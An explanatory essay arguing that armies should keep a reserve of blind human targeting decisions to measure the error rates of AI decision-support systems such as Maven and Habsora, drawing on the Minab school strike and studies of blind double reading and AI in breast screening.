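# Keeping a reserve of independent human targeting decisions to check machine recommendations

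## How machines and people share the choice of military targets

A military decision-support system is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. The United States and Israel have both used such systems in recent wars, and officials in both countries insist that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study of this software by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco for a Washington research centre, opens with that quotation.

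The final decision usually comes after the recommendation, though. An analyst opens a file because the software has flagged a building, reads the evidence the software has gathered, and then agrees or disagrees. Suppose the analysts in a headquarters agree 95 times out of 100 (an invented figure). The software may be very good, or the analysts may be tired, short of time, or reluctant to overrule the software. Nobody can tell from the approvals alone which explanation is right, or what the analysts would have chosen on their own.

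Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when an army can generate thousands of targets and approve them in seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed or why. The article is a polemic, and Israel disputes its account of how the army works. But the point about signatures would also apply to a slower, more careful headquarters if its analysts saw the machine's recommendation before making their own judgment.

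One possible remedy is for an army to keep a reserve of targeting decisions that people make without seeing the machine's recommendation, so that it can test the machine against them. No published document seems to describe the whole scheme, but parts of it have precedents, some well outside the military. The best-measured precedent is in breast screening.

### From intelligence to strike

The example here is an imaginary warehouse on the edge of a town, where an armed group may be storing rockets. The steps that follow are roughly the ones that real military staffs take, though armies divide them up differently. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment after the attack. An unnamed Israeli military official counted seven stages in *IDF* (2026), a report by the broadcaster i24NEWS on the army's response to a critical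 documentary.

Analysts first collect whatever satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports they can. If something ties the warehouse to the group, they develop it as a target by establishing what the building is, exactly where it stands, what it does for the enemy and what lies around it. They put this information in a target folder. Somebody then nominates the warehouse. A nomination is a formal proposal to treat an object or person as a target. American planners also use the word for a slightly later step, when commands propose targets for the prioritised list used to plan a day's air attacks. In the standard 72-hour cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, development, nomination and prioritisation together take about 24 hours, and the list closes 36 hours before the flights begin.

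Intelligence staff then vet the target by checking whether the evidence in the folder is sound. In Israel, according to the official, a separate intelligence officer does this and decides whether to designate the target. Staff also have to keep the warehouse off the target list if it turns out to be a protected place, and mistakes at this step can be clerical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a planner who works from an old spreadsheet after colleagues have moved a building to the no-strike list. Software that gives everyone the same current list would prevent that mistake, so machines in a headquarters can reduce errors as well as cause them.

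Operational planners then choose a munition and a time. Legal advisers review the plan and can attach conditions or send it back. A commander weighs expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and approves, restricts or rejects the strike. The Israeli official described two more stages: a last check with fresh surveillance, when the attack can still be cancelled, and a review afterwards by a unit that took no part in the earlier work.

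Software could be involved at any point in the choice of targets, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a University of Southern Denmark review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024). They are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps its user, and they found many instances in which the software appears to diminish the user's role instead.

Software's influence on an attack depends on the stage at which it is used. Software that helps schedule the aircraft affects how an attack on a warehouse goes, while software that first brought the warehouse to an analyst's attention affects every later step. The vetting officer, the lawyer and the commander may all be scrupulous, but they are working from a folder that exists because a machine suggested the target. Reviewing that folder gives them no reason to look at the garage two streets away, which the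 machine did not flag.

### Maven and Habsora in 2026

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, is used at many of these steps. It combines imagery, sensor reports and intelligence, helps staff identify and prioritise targets, and helps them build and share the folders. Once a person approves, it sends the target and the fire order to the artillery. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, when it did not perform especially well, and by early 2026 every American combatant command held licences.

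Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of Maven users doubled between January and September, during the war with Iran, and that in March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme of record by the end of the fiscal year. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Harper gives no figure for how many of these targets turned out to be what the planners thought they were.

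Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, Croxton reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This is probably a gain for most purposes, but it may make a human check harder to arrange, because an analyst working without Maven's recommendations needs another way to get the same intelligence.

Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel" in the army's translation, has a narrower job, according to the army. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it in an operation in 2021. The IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) says that Habsora combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group, so that an analyst can concentrate on those. It says the analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational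 commander decides whether to strike. An intelligence official quoted in the NZ Herald similarly said that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems.

Other accounts are much less reassuring. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites reports that Habsora produces ready-made targets with estimates of likely civilian casualties, and that the analyst does little more than confirm the targets. A second RUSI analysis, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, cites claims that the human check takes less than a minute, and suggests that too much trust in the machine, pressure to produce many targets, and fatigue all contribute. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present their documentary on Gaza as the testimony of those responsible for the killing. The official who spoke to i24NEWS replied that the people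 in the film had worked only at the first of the seven stages and could not see the later ones, and denied that AI produces lists of targets at all. The official had not seen the full film, and the army says it cannot verify what the witnesses describe.

Outsiders cannot determine how thorough the Israeli checks are. But by the army's own account, the analyst judges a target after the machine has suggested it, which is a problem however thorough the checks are. The defence that the witnesses knew only the intelligence stage does not remove this problem, because Habsora is used at that stage.

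### Two meanings of "validation"

Soldiers and engineers both talk about validation, and they mean different things by it.

Target validation means confirming that a particular target is lawful and correct. American doctrine makes it a separate step after vetting, in which staff ask whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, called the selection and validation of targets a critical function and quoted a Pentagon manual's warning that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies".

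In system validation, engineers measure how often a system is right, over many cases and under the conditions in which people will use it. The magazine Screen Daily reports that, according to the film *NAZA*, the Israeli army considered a "15% error rate" acceptable. Whether or not that is true, an error rate describes a system's performance over many cases, so examining a single target, such as one warehouse, could not confirm or refute it.

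Armies' published rules are mostly about target validation. The IDF requires a separate assessment for each strike and forbids approval by category. It also says that its tools make analysts less prone to error in general, but gives no error rate. Ben Daniel objects that judging attacks one at a time, as the laws of war do, shows almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. Properly validating each target might still lead to a good overall result, but the army would have to know that its validations were sound. If everyone validating targets had already seen the machine's recommendation, a larger number of validations would be no better evidence of that.

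A reserve of independent human targeting decisions is mainly a tool for validating the machine system. Its least demanding form is an audit sample, in which staff pick cases at random, reviewers judge them without seeing the machine's output, and the army uses the results to estimate error rates while operations continue. An audit completed a week after an attack cannot protect the people attacked. Commanders can instead require the blind judgment before an attack may proceed. This pre-strike review can also stop individual mistakes, but it delays attacks.

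### Counting the errors

To identify errors in targeting judgments, an army needs a reference standard, the best available finding of what is true, to score them against. For the warehouse, that might be what soldiers find when they later search the building. The standard also depends on how "target" is defined. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, records an American reservation on the word. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group that a force can act on to create an effect, while the American definition requires that the thing perform a function for the threat. Two reviewers with the same photographs could disagree simply because they had learned different definitions.

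A false nomination is a nomination of something that is not a valid target. NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 is a famous error that people made without modern AI. A missed target is a valid target that nobody nominated. In the invented example that follows, a machine has sorted 100 buildings and a perfect reference standard is available.

| | Valid target | Not a valid target | Total |
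|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine nominates | 16 | 6 (false nominations) | 22 |
| Machine does not nominate | 4 (missed targets) | 74 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

This machine's error rate can be correctly stated in several ways. It got 10 of the 100 buildings wrong, which is 10 per cent. Of its 22 nominations, 6 were false, which is 27 per cent, and this figure matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a nomination. It wrongly nominated 6 of the 80 buildings that were not valid targets (7.5 per cent) and missed 4 of the 20 that were (20 per cent). An error rate of "15 per cent" is therefore close to meaningless unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of and who checked the machine's answers.

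Suppose officers review the 22 nominations with the machine's recommendation in front of them, approve 21 and reject one of the false ones. They have agreed with the machine about 95 per cent of the time, as in the headquarters at the start, yet nearly a quarter of the targets they approved (5 of 21) are wrong. A unit that inspects the results of the strikes might eventually discover those five errors, but not the four missed targets, because nobody struck them and nobody in the chain had a reason to open a file on any of the 78 buildings that the machine did not nominate.

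These officers show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list it among the main risks of decision-support software. They also list a related risk, that officers who would once have double-checked a report may stop because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The officers would have shown it if they had rejected ten of the sixteen valid nominations because they disliked taking advice from software.

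Both definitions use the word "warrants", which makes them hard to apply in practice. If a machine's nominations were nearly always right, an approval rate of 95 per cent might be sensible or even slightly too low. So a commander who sees only the approval rate cannot tell whether the staff trust the machine too much, too little or about the right amount. The commander first needs to know how accurate the machine is, and that has to be measured using judgments the machine did not influence.

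An army can get independent human targeting decisions in three main ways. In a blind second review, a reviewer judges a case without seeing what the machine or the first analyst concluded, and somebody then examines the cases where the reviewer disagrees with either of them. With human-originated nominations, analysts search for targets without a machine's prompt, which gives the army some chance of finding what the machine missed. A red cell is a separate team that works on the same problem as the main staff and builds its own target list, for comparison with the list the staff and the machine produced together.

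## What makes a human decision independent of the machine

All three methods depend on human decisions being "independent", a term people use loosely. An analyst who glances at a machine's recommendation and signs it has made a human decision, and so has one who found the same target alone, from photographs that no software had sorted. Several arrangements lie between these two, and an army learns different things about its machine from each.

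### Five grades of independence

The arrangements can be ranked by how much chance the machine has had to influence the person's judgment. From weakest to strongest:

1. A person approves the recommendation after seeing it.
2. A person sees the recommendation and then re-examines the evidence.
3. A person judges a case that the machine selected, without seeing what it concluded.
4. A person judges a case blind, from a file that the machine did not assemble.
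5. A person finds the target without any prompt.

Simple approval catches mistakes that are obvious from the recommendation itself. If the software labels a building a rocket store and the picture beside the label shows a clinic, an officer will probably withhold approval. Approval also establishes who took responsibility for the attack, but it is very weak evidence that the machine was right.

Re-examination is much better. An analyst who opens the underlying material may find that an intercepted call was about a different warehouse, or that the key photograph is three years old. A rejection on those grounds is strong evidence of an error, because the analyst had to go against the suggestion to make it. An acceptance is weaker evidence that the recommendation is right, because the analyst has asked whether anything is wrong with it instead of the more useful question of what the building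 is. To someone who has just read the words "probable rocket store", a lorry unloading at night looks like a rocket delivery, when they might otherwise have taken it for a furniture delivery.

Judging a case blind removes the machine's influence, provided the reviewer cannot tell what the machine concluded. If every file is a machine nomination, the reviewer knows that conclusion before opening it. Staff therefore have to mix in buildings that the machine passed over. Including these buildings also means the reviewer might find targets the machine missed, whereas a review of nominations alone might reveal only the false ones.

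The file itself can also reveal much of the software's conclusion, for example if the software has picked five photographs and two intercepts out of several hundred. The remedy is for another analyst to start with only the address and collect the material from the original sources. The reviewer may then see something the machine's file left out. This takes more work, especially where software such as Maven has replaced the older systems.

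An analyst who searches without a prompt starts from a question, such as where an armed group keeps its rockets. This arrangement is the most independent, but an analyst who did not nominate a particular garage may have judged it harmless or may never have looked at it. A blind review of the machine's nominations mixed with other candidates is therefore more useful for estimating how many of those nominations are false.

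### Israel's "complete match"

In 2023 the Israeli army said its goal for Habsora was a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, RUSI reported. This could describe a sound safeguard, in which two judges who have not communicated must both identify a building as a rocket store before anyone attacks it. If each wrongly accepts one harmless building in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both accept only one in a hundred. But the pair will miss more valid targets than a single judge would, because either can veto a strike. If each misses one valid target in ten, the pair will miss 19 in a hundred.

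The calculation works only if each judge decides before learning the other's decision. On the page that the IDF updated in October 2026, the analyst considers Habsora's suggestion first and then carries out the "independent" examination, which draws on the sources behind the suggestion and on others where relevant. In the ranking above, this is re-examination after seeing the recommendation. Some analysts will still disagree with the suggestion, but seeing it first can lead them to agree whether or not it is right, so their agreement is as hard to interpret as any other approval rate.

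Making a match the goal also gives analysts an incentive to stop objecting. If they did, the goal could be met even if engineers had not improved the machine enough for careful analysts to agree with it. The army could learn most from cases where the machine and the analyst differ but, as RUSI pointed out, it had not described what happens in those cases.

The army has a reasonable case that the examination is real. According to *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), the army answered ACRI's freedom of information request in February 2024. It said that the system, Habsora (The Gospel), gives the analyst the information behind each recommendation in a form that is easy to collect and understand. It said that a person then examines the intelligence independently, and at least one other party separately reviews and approves the decision.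 The army adds that the analyst must have training and authorisation, that a binding procedure governs the work, and that a suggestion from Habsora can never be the sole basis for a target. An analyst who can see the sources can spot a bad one. Seeing the recommendation first does not by itself make the review a sham, since appeal judges also read the lower court's ruling before they decide.

Still, nobody would use the share of rulings upheld on appeal to measure how often the lower courts are right. Similarly, the army's procedure may be a decent way to check one target (what this report earlier called target validation) but provide little evidence about the system. The second approver does not obviously change this. That officer acts separately from the analyst, but nothing in the army's account indicates that the officer decides without seeing Habsora's suggestion. ACRI was not satisfied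 with a later letter from the army's lawyers, and in April 2024 it asked the attorney general to set up an external investigation.

The army's page does not report how often analysts reject a suggestion, or how often analysts who have not seen it reach the same conclusion. Both figures would help to settle whether analysts decide independently of the machine. If, as the army says, its tools generate no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach, it could probably produce the second figure by having a few analysts work through a sample of the same buildings without Habsora.

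Analysts who don't see the machine's suggestions might still repeat some of its mistakes. The Israeli army says its Habsora system works on intelligence that analysts have already assessed and categorised. Suppose an analyst wrongly tagged a warehouse as an armed group's property two years ago. Habsora suggests the warehouse partly because of the tag, and the analyst who checks the suggestion finds the tag and takes it as confirmation, so one human mistake looks like two pieces of evidence. Hiding the suggestion would not solve this, because the tag would still be in the file.

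### Unseen output and unshared errors

A person's judgment is procedurally independent if the person has not seen the machine's output. It is statistically independent if the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's, so that a machine error on a building makes a human error there no more likely. An army can ensure procedural independence by controlling who sees which screen, but it cannot order statistical independence and needs a reference standard to measure how close it has come.

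The difference matters because of what happens when both are wrong. Let *e*₁ be the machine's error rate, *e*₂ the reviewer's error rate, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the two make exactly the same ones. The chance that both are wrong about a building is then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

The first term is the chance that two unrelated errors coincide, and the second is the amount added by shared errors. The derivation scores each judgment 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The covariance of the two scores is then the chance that both are wrong minus *e*₁*e*₂, and the standard deviation of each score is the square root of *e*(1 − *e*). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging this gives the formula.

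If the machine and the reviewer are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09*r*. The table applies it to 100 invented buildings, each either a valid target or not.

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Machine and reviewer agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Machine's 10 errors that the reviewer contradicts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 82 | 1.2% | 9 |
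| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 6.0% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 0 |

Agreement rises as the reviewer becomes less useful. In the bottom row, the reviewer matches the machine completely and contributes nothing. Two perfect judges would match completely too. A machine and a reviewer that each erred slightly less than 5 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, would also agree on 91 buildings in 100, but only about one in 400 of their agreed answers would be wrong, compared with about one in 17 in the middle row.

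Errors can be correlated even if no reviewer has seen the machine's answers and the records are sound. Suppose that the machine and the reviewer always judge 80 of the 100 buildings correctly, because those are clear, but the other 20 are so ambiguous that each does no better than a coin toss. Each will be wrong about 10 buildings on average, as before, but both will be wrong about five of the same buildings rather than one, which gives an *r* of about 0.44. So even an army that runs a blind review should expect its reviewers to miss some of the machine's errors, as radiologists do when a mammogram is hard to read.

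A single value of *r* can also hide a difference between the two kinds of error. Reviewers might share the machine's tendency to nominate harmless buildings but not its tendency to overlook valid targets, or the reverse. An army with enough cases should estimate the correlation separately for false nominations and missed targets.

### The school at Minab

An outdated record is a more dangerous source of shared error than an ambiguous photograph, because the record may look clear. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the number of dead at more than 150, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A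 wall has separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found that the United States was at fault and that outdated targeting data may have been the reason. According to Human Rights Watch's (2026) account of the newspaper's report, officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the inquiry said they did not yet know why officers had used the old data or who had failed to verify it.

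Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that fuller findings reached Central Command in April. In mid-October the Pentagon still planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), so most of the detail comes from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Cohen's sources said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was badly out of date.

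AI's role is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target lists over many years. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. Those officials listed too much reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission accused the United States of war crimes, including the attack on the school. None of these accounts establishes that a machine recommended the school as a target, so Minab is not a proven case of people deferring to software.

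It does seem to be a case of repeated human review failing because the reviewers relied on the same stale information. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and that without comparing new satellite photographs to old ones they had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A blind reviewer or a machine relying on the same record would have been in the same position. Even an analyst who searched the database for naval facilities unprompted would have found the school listed as one. For this building, errors could have been almost perfectly correlated even with the strongest procedural independence.

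Better evidence was available. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* reports that satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard, and Albergotti notes that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. An analyst who had seen a recommendation to strike and then looked at the December images would have had a better chance of preventing the attack than a blind reviewer with a file from 2013. The grades rank decisions by the machine's influence on the person, but an army also has to ask where the person's evidence comes from. Reading the same old record a second time adds very little verification, and Human Rights Watch notes that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

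Software might supply the independent evidence. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can compare far more images and public sources than the existing human-led process can. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automated check against services such as Google Maps that would refer anomalies to a person. That seems sensible, although it is easy to design a check for a known error. The check also would not have been enough by itself if commanders went ahead despite warnings, as Cohen's sources say they did.

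### Blind today, after years of use

An analyst's habits may be another source of shared error. Suppose an analyst joins the reserve after working with a recommendation system for five years. The army makes the procedure fully blind by switching off the recommendations, having a colleague assemble the files by hand, and using fresh sources. But the analyst has seen thousands of the machine's nominations and may have learned from them what a rocket store is supposed to look like. If the machine gives too much weight to lorries that arrive at night, the analyst may do so as well.

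This is a conjecture about targeting staff. It differs from the worry that people lose their skills when a machine does the work, because loss of skill raises the reviewer's error rate, *e*₂, while absorbing the machine's habits raises *r* and can do so without changing *e*₂.

Suppose an army tests two groups of analysts on 100 old cases in which soldiers later searched the building, so the right answers are known. The machine gets ten of them wrong. Analysts who have never used the system also get ten wrong, but only two of these are cases that the machine got wrong. Long-standing users get ten wrong too, including six that the machine got wrong. The groups would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but the first would expose eight of the machine's ten errors and the second only four.

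The comparison would be imperfect because people who have never used the system may also be younger or come from another branch. It also would not prove that users had picked up the machine's habits, since the engineers may have trained the machine on the decisions of people like them. When the army chooses who should staff the reserve, the number of errors people share with the machine matters more than the cause. The army needs to run the test while it still has experienced analysts who have not worked with the machine.

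## Blind double reading of mammograms and the arrival of AI

An army needs many cases with known answers to find out which errors its people share with its machine. Breast screening programmes have hundreds of thousands of such cases. Programmes differ in whether the second of two readers can see the first reader's conclusion, and researchers have more recently added AI as another reader. The results give some idea of how much an independent judgment helps, with and without a machine.

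### Recall, arbitration and interval cancers

The English programme invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers examine each woman's images, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, in which a third reader or a small group makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers choose recall.

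Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer. Doctors take more images and, if they are still suspicious, a biopsy, which is a tissue sample that a pathologist examines. The biopsy is the reference standard for recalled women. For women who were not recalled, researchers have to wait to see whether interval cancers appear, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grew after the screening, and the readers missed others.

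Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer. A recall that finds no cancer resembles a false nomination in targeting, and an interval cancer resembles a missed target.

A second reader can find cancers that a competent first reader misses. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands, where both readers worked blind and the programme recalled every woman whom either flagged. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers added another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 had a false alarm, so the programme found 13 per cent more cancers. The invasive cancers that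 only the second reader caught were more often low grade, and a few might never have harmed the woman.

### Second readers who can see the first opinion

The largest comparison of blind and non-blind reading, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres in England between 2012 and 2014. The centres' software had a blind setting that replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". A second reader could still have looked it up in the paper notes, but few would have had the time. About a third of the women had a blind second reader.

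When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed in 38.6 per cent of cases if blind and in 33.0 per cent if not. A disagreement triggers arbitration, but if the second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, most centres send the woman for tests without further review.

The final results slightly favoured blind reading, as one would expect. The positive predictive value was 22.1 per cent with a blind second reader and 20.6 per cent without. Centres recalled 3.96 per cent of women with blind reading and 4.16 per cent without, a difference of two women in every thousand. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ (8.8 and 8.6 per thousand women), and sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was practically the same.

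It is hard to be sure that blinding caused even these differences, because nobody assigned it at random. Fourteen centres nearly always used the blind setting, 23 almost never did, and only six did a fair amount of both. The blind centres may have had more experienced readers, or different patients. First readers give their opinion before the second reader does, so if blinding were the only difference between centres, first readers should have recalled the same share of women everywhere. They recalled 5.09 per cent where the second reader was blind and 5.35 per cent where the second reader was not. For second readers, the figures were 4.73 and 5.18 per cent. More than half of the second readers' raw gap therefore also appears among first readers, whom blinding could hardly have affected unless they work differently when they know a colleague will see their opinion.

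Cooper and colleagues adjusted for the women's ages and for differences between readers and centres, and found a similar reduction in recalls within the six mixed centres. This strengthens the finding, but readers in those centres could choose the setting themselves, and their choice may have depended on who was reading.

The evidence that second readers copied first readers is stronger than the evidence that copying did harm. If second readers at the blind centres were simply less inclined to recall women, they should also have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed. But for a woman at her first screening, the estimated chance that the second reader would recall her after the first had passed her was 2.3 per cent, whether or not the second reading was blind. Second readers therefore copied only the recalls. One plausible reason is that readers pass about 95 women in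 100, so another "normal" gives a colleague very little information, while a recall gives much more.

An older Dutch comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found a larger effect. Blind double reading caught 83 per cent of cancers, compared with 76 per cent for non-blind reading, and there were 1.5 interval cancers per thousand screenings instead of 2.1. False alarms also rose, from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of screenings. The difference from England is probably due largely to how disagreements were handled. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so independent reading increased both detected cancers and false alarms. In England an arbitrator settled disagreements, and the benefit of independence was fewer unnecessary recalls.

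The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to arbitrate the original readers' disagreements. Sensitivity fell to 76 per cent for blind reading and about 73 per cent for non-blind reading, so arbitration removed more than half of blind reading's advantage. An organisation that makes its reviewers independent therefore also has to decide whose judgement prevails when they disagree.

Access to a colleague's opinion affects some readers more than others. In north-east Scotland, the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion but may choose to look at it. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 examinations from the region. They found that second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less with those who were less experienced. Several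 readers' average agreement with the same partners also changed depending on who read first. The order should not matter if readings are fully independent, so some second readers were probably looking at the first opinion. The records do not show who looked. Agreement had no detectable link with the number of cancers found, but the researchers could easily have missed a link because they had only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers.

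### AI as a separate reader

A screening AI gives each set of images a score, and the programme treats a score above some threshold as a flag. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, a Stockholm hospital used such a system alongside its two radiologists, who each read the images without seeing the AI's output or the other radiologist's opinion. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case with full access to the AI's scores and markings, and decided whether to recall her.

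In this paired design, all three readers assessed every woman's mammograms, so the researchers could work out afterwards what any combination of them would have found.

| Readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

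The two radiologists together missed 19 of the 269 cancers that the three readers found between them, the AI alone missed 23, and one radiologist with the AI missed eight. Two good readers of different kinds did slightly better than two of the same kind, as the earlier arithmetic about shared errors would suggest.

An army would want such a list of each reader's misses from a reserve. The list would have been much less informative if the radiologists had seen the AI's marks first, because nobody could then have told whether a radiologist who flagged the same cancer as the AI would have found it unaided.

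The study also did no biopsy when all three readers cleared a woman, so the 269 cancers are only those that at least one reader flagged. Some of the rest will eventually appear as interval cancers. But these cannot show which combination of readers would have led to the fewest interval cancers, because all three read every woman's mammograms. Lunit, the company that makes the AI, reimbursed the hospital's costs.

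A German screening unit tried a similar arrangement with different software. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report on 15,356 women, among whom the readers found 115 cancers. Only the AI flagged ten of these, but it missed 13 that the radiologists caught. Nine of the ten were invasive, all of a relatively slow-growing type, while the 13 included four "triple-negative" cancers, which tend to be aggressive. These numbers are too small to support a general rule about which cancers AI misses, but a programme that only counted errors would have had no reason to look into the difference. The extra reader also raised the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264.

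Lehnen and colleagues point out that paired readings let a programme check its readers and its software against each other, unlike a trial that assigns each woman to one method or the other. They also concede that their radiologists may not have stayed fully independent, because every reader learned the AI's results in the discussions and may have applied what they learned to the next day's reading. The same concern applies to analysts who join a reserve after years of working with a recommendation system, but the radiologists could have been influenced within months.

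### How arbitration can dismiss a correct finding

In Stockholm, the radiologists who discussed the flagged cases knew whether the AI or a colleague had flagged each one, and they treated the two groups very differently. In a 2025 follow-up analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted 5,489 flagged women by who had flagged them. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

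| Flagged by | Women | Recalled | Cancer, among those recalled | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

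Women whom only the AI had flagged were a third as likely to be recalled as women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but among the women recalled, those flagged by the AI had cancer more than six times as often. Part of this difference in cancer rates could arise because the radiologists recalled only the most alarming of the AI's cases. A high share of those women would then have cancer even if the AI's flags were no better than a colleague's, so the figures alone don't establish that the radiologists were badly biased against the AI.

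The last column avoids this problem by counting cancers against all the flags, whether or not a recall followed. By that measure, an AI flag was still about twice as likely as a radiologist's to lead to a cancer diagnosis, despite the much lower recall rate. The true figure could be higher, because nobody took biopsies from the 1,800 women whose AI flags the radiologists dismissed. But about 99 in 100 of the flags raised only by the AI led to no cancer diagnosis at the time, so dismissing most of them was not unreasonable. In their first paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggested that the panel leaned towards dismissal because it knew that two colleagues had already looked at the images and seen nothing wrong.

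*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer look at the dismissed findings, because the researchers knew which women were later diagnosed with cancer. They took old mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader's opinion with that of an AI made by Google, which employed some of the researchers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases as they would have done in the clinic. For comparison, they also arbitrated the original disagreements between two human readers. The analysis covered 45,602 women and counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those that nobody had spotted at the time.

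Before arbitration, the combination of one reader and the AI had flagged 32 per cent of the later interval cancers, against 15 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration the figures were 9 and 6 per cent. The AI had picked up early signs of a good many cancers, and the arbitrators threw most of them out. In the end the two methods were about equally accurate, with sensitivity of 49 per cent for the AI arrangement and 48 per cent for two people. (These figures look low because they count cancers that only appeared up to three years later.)

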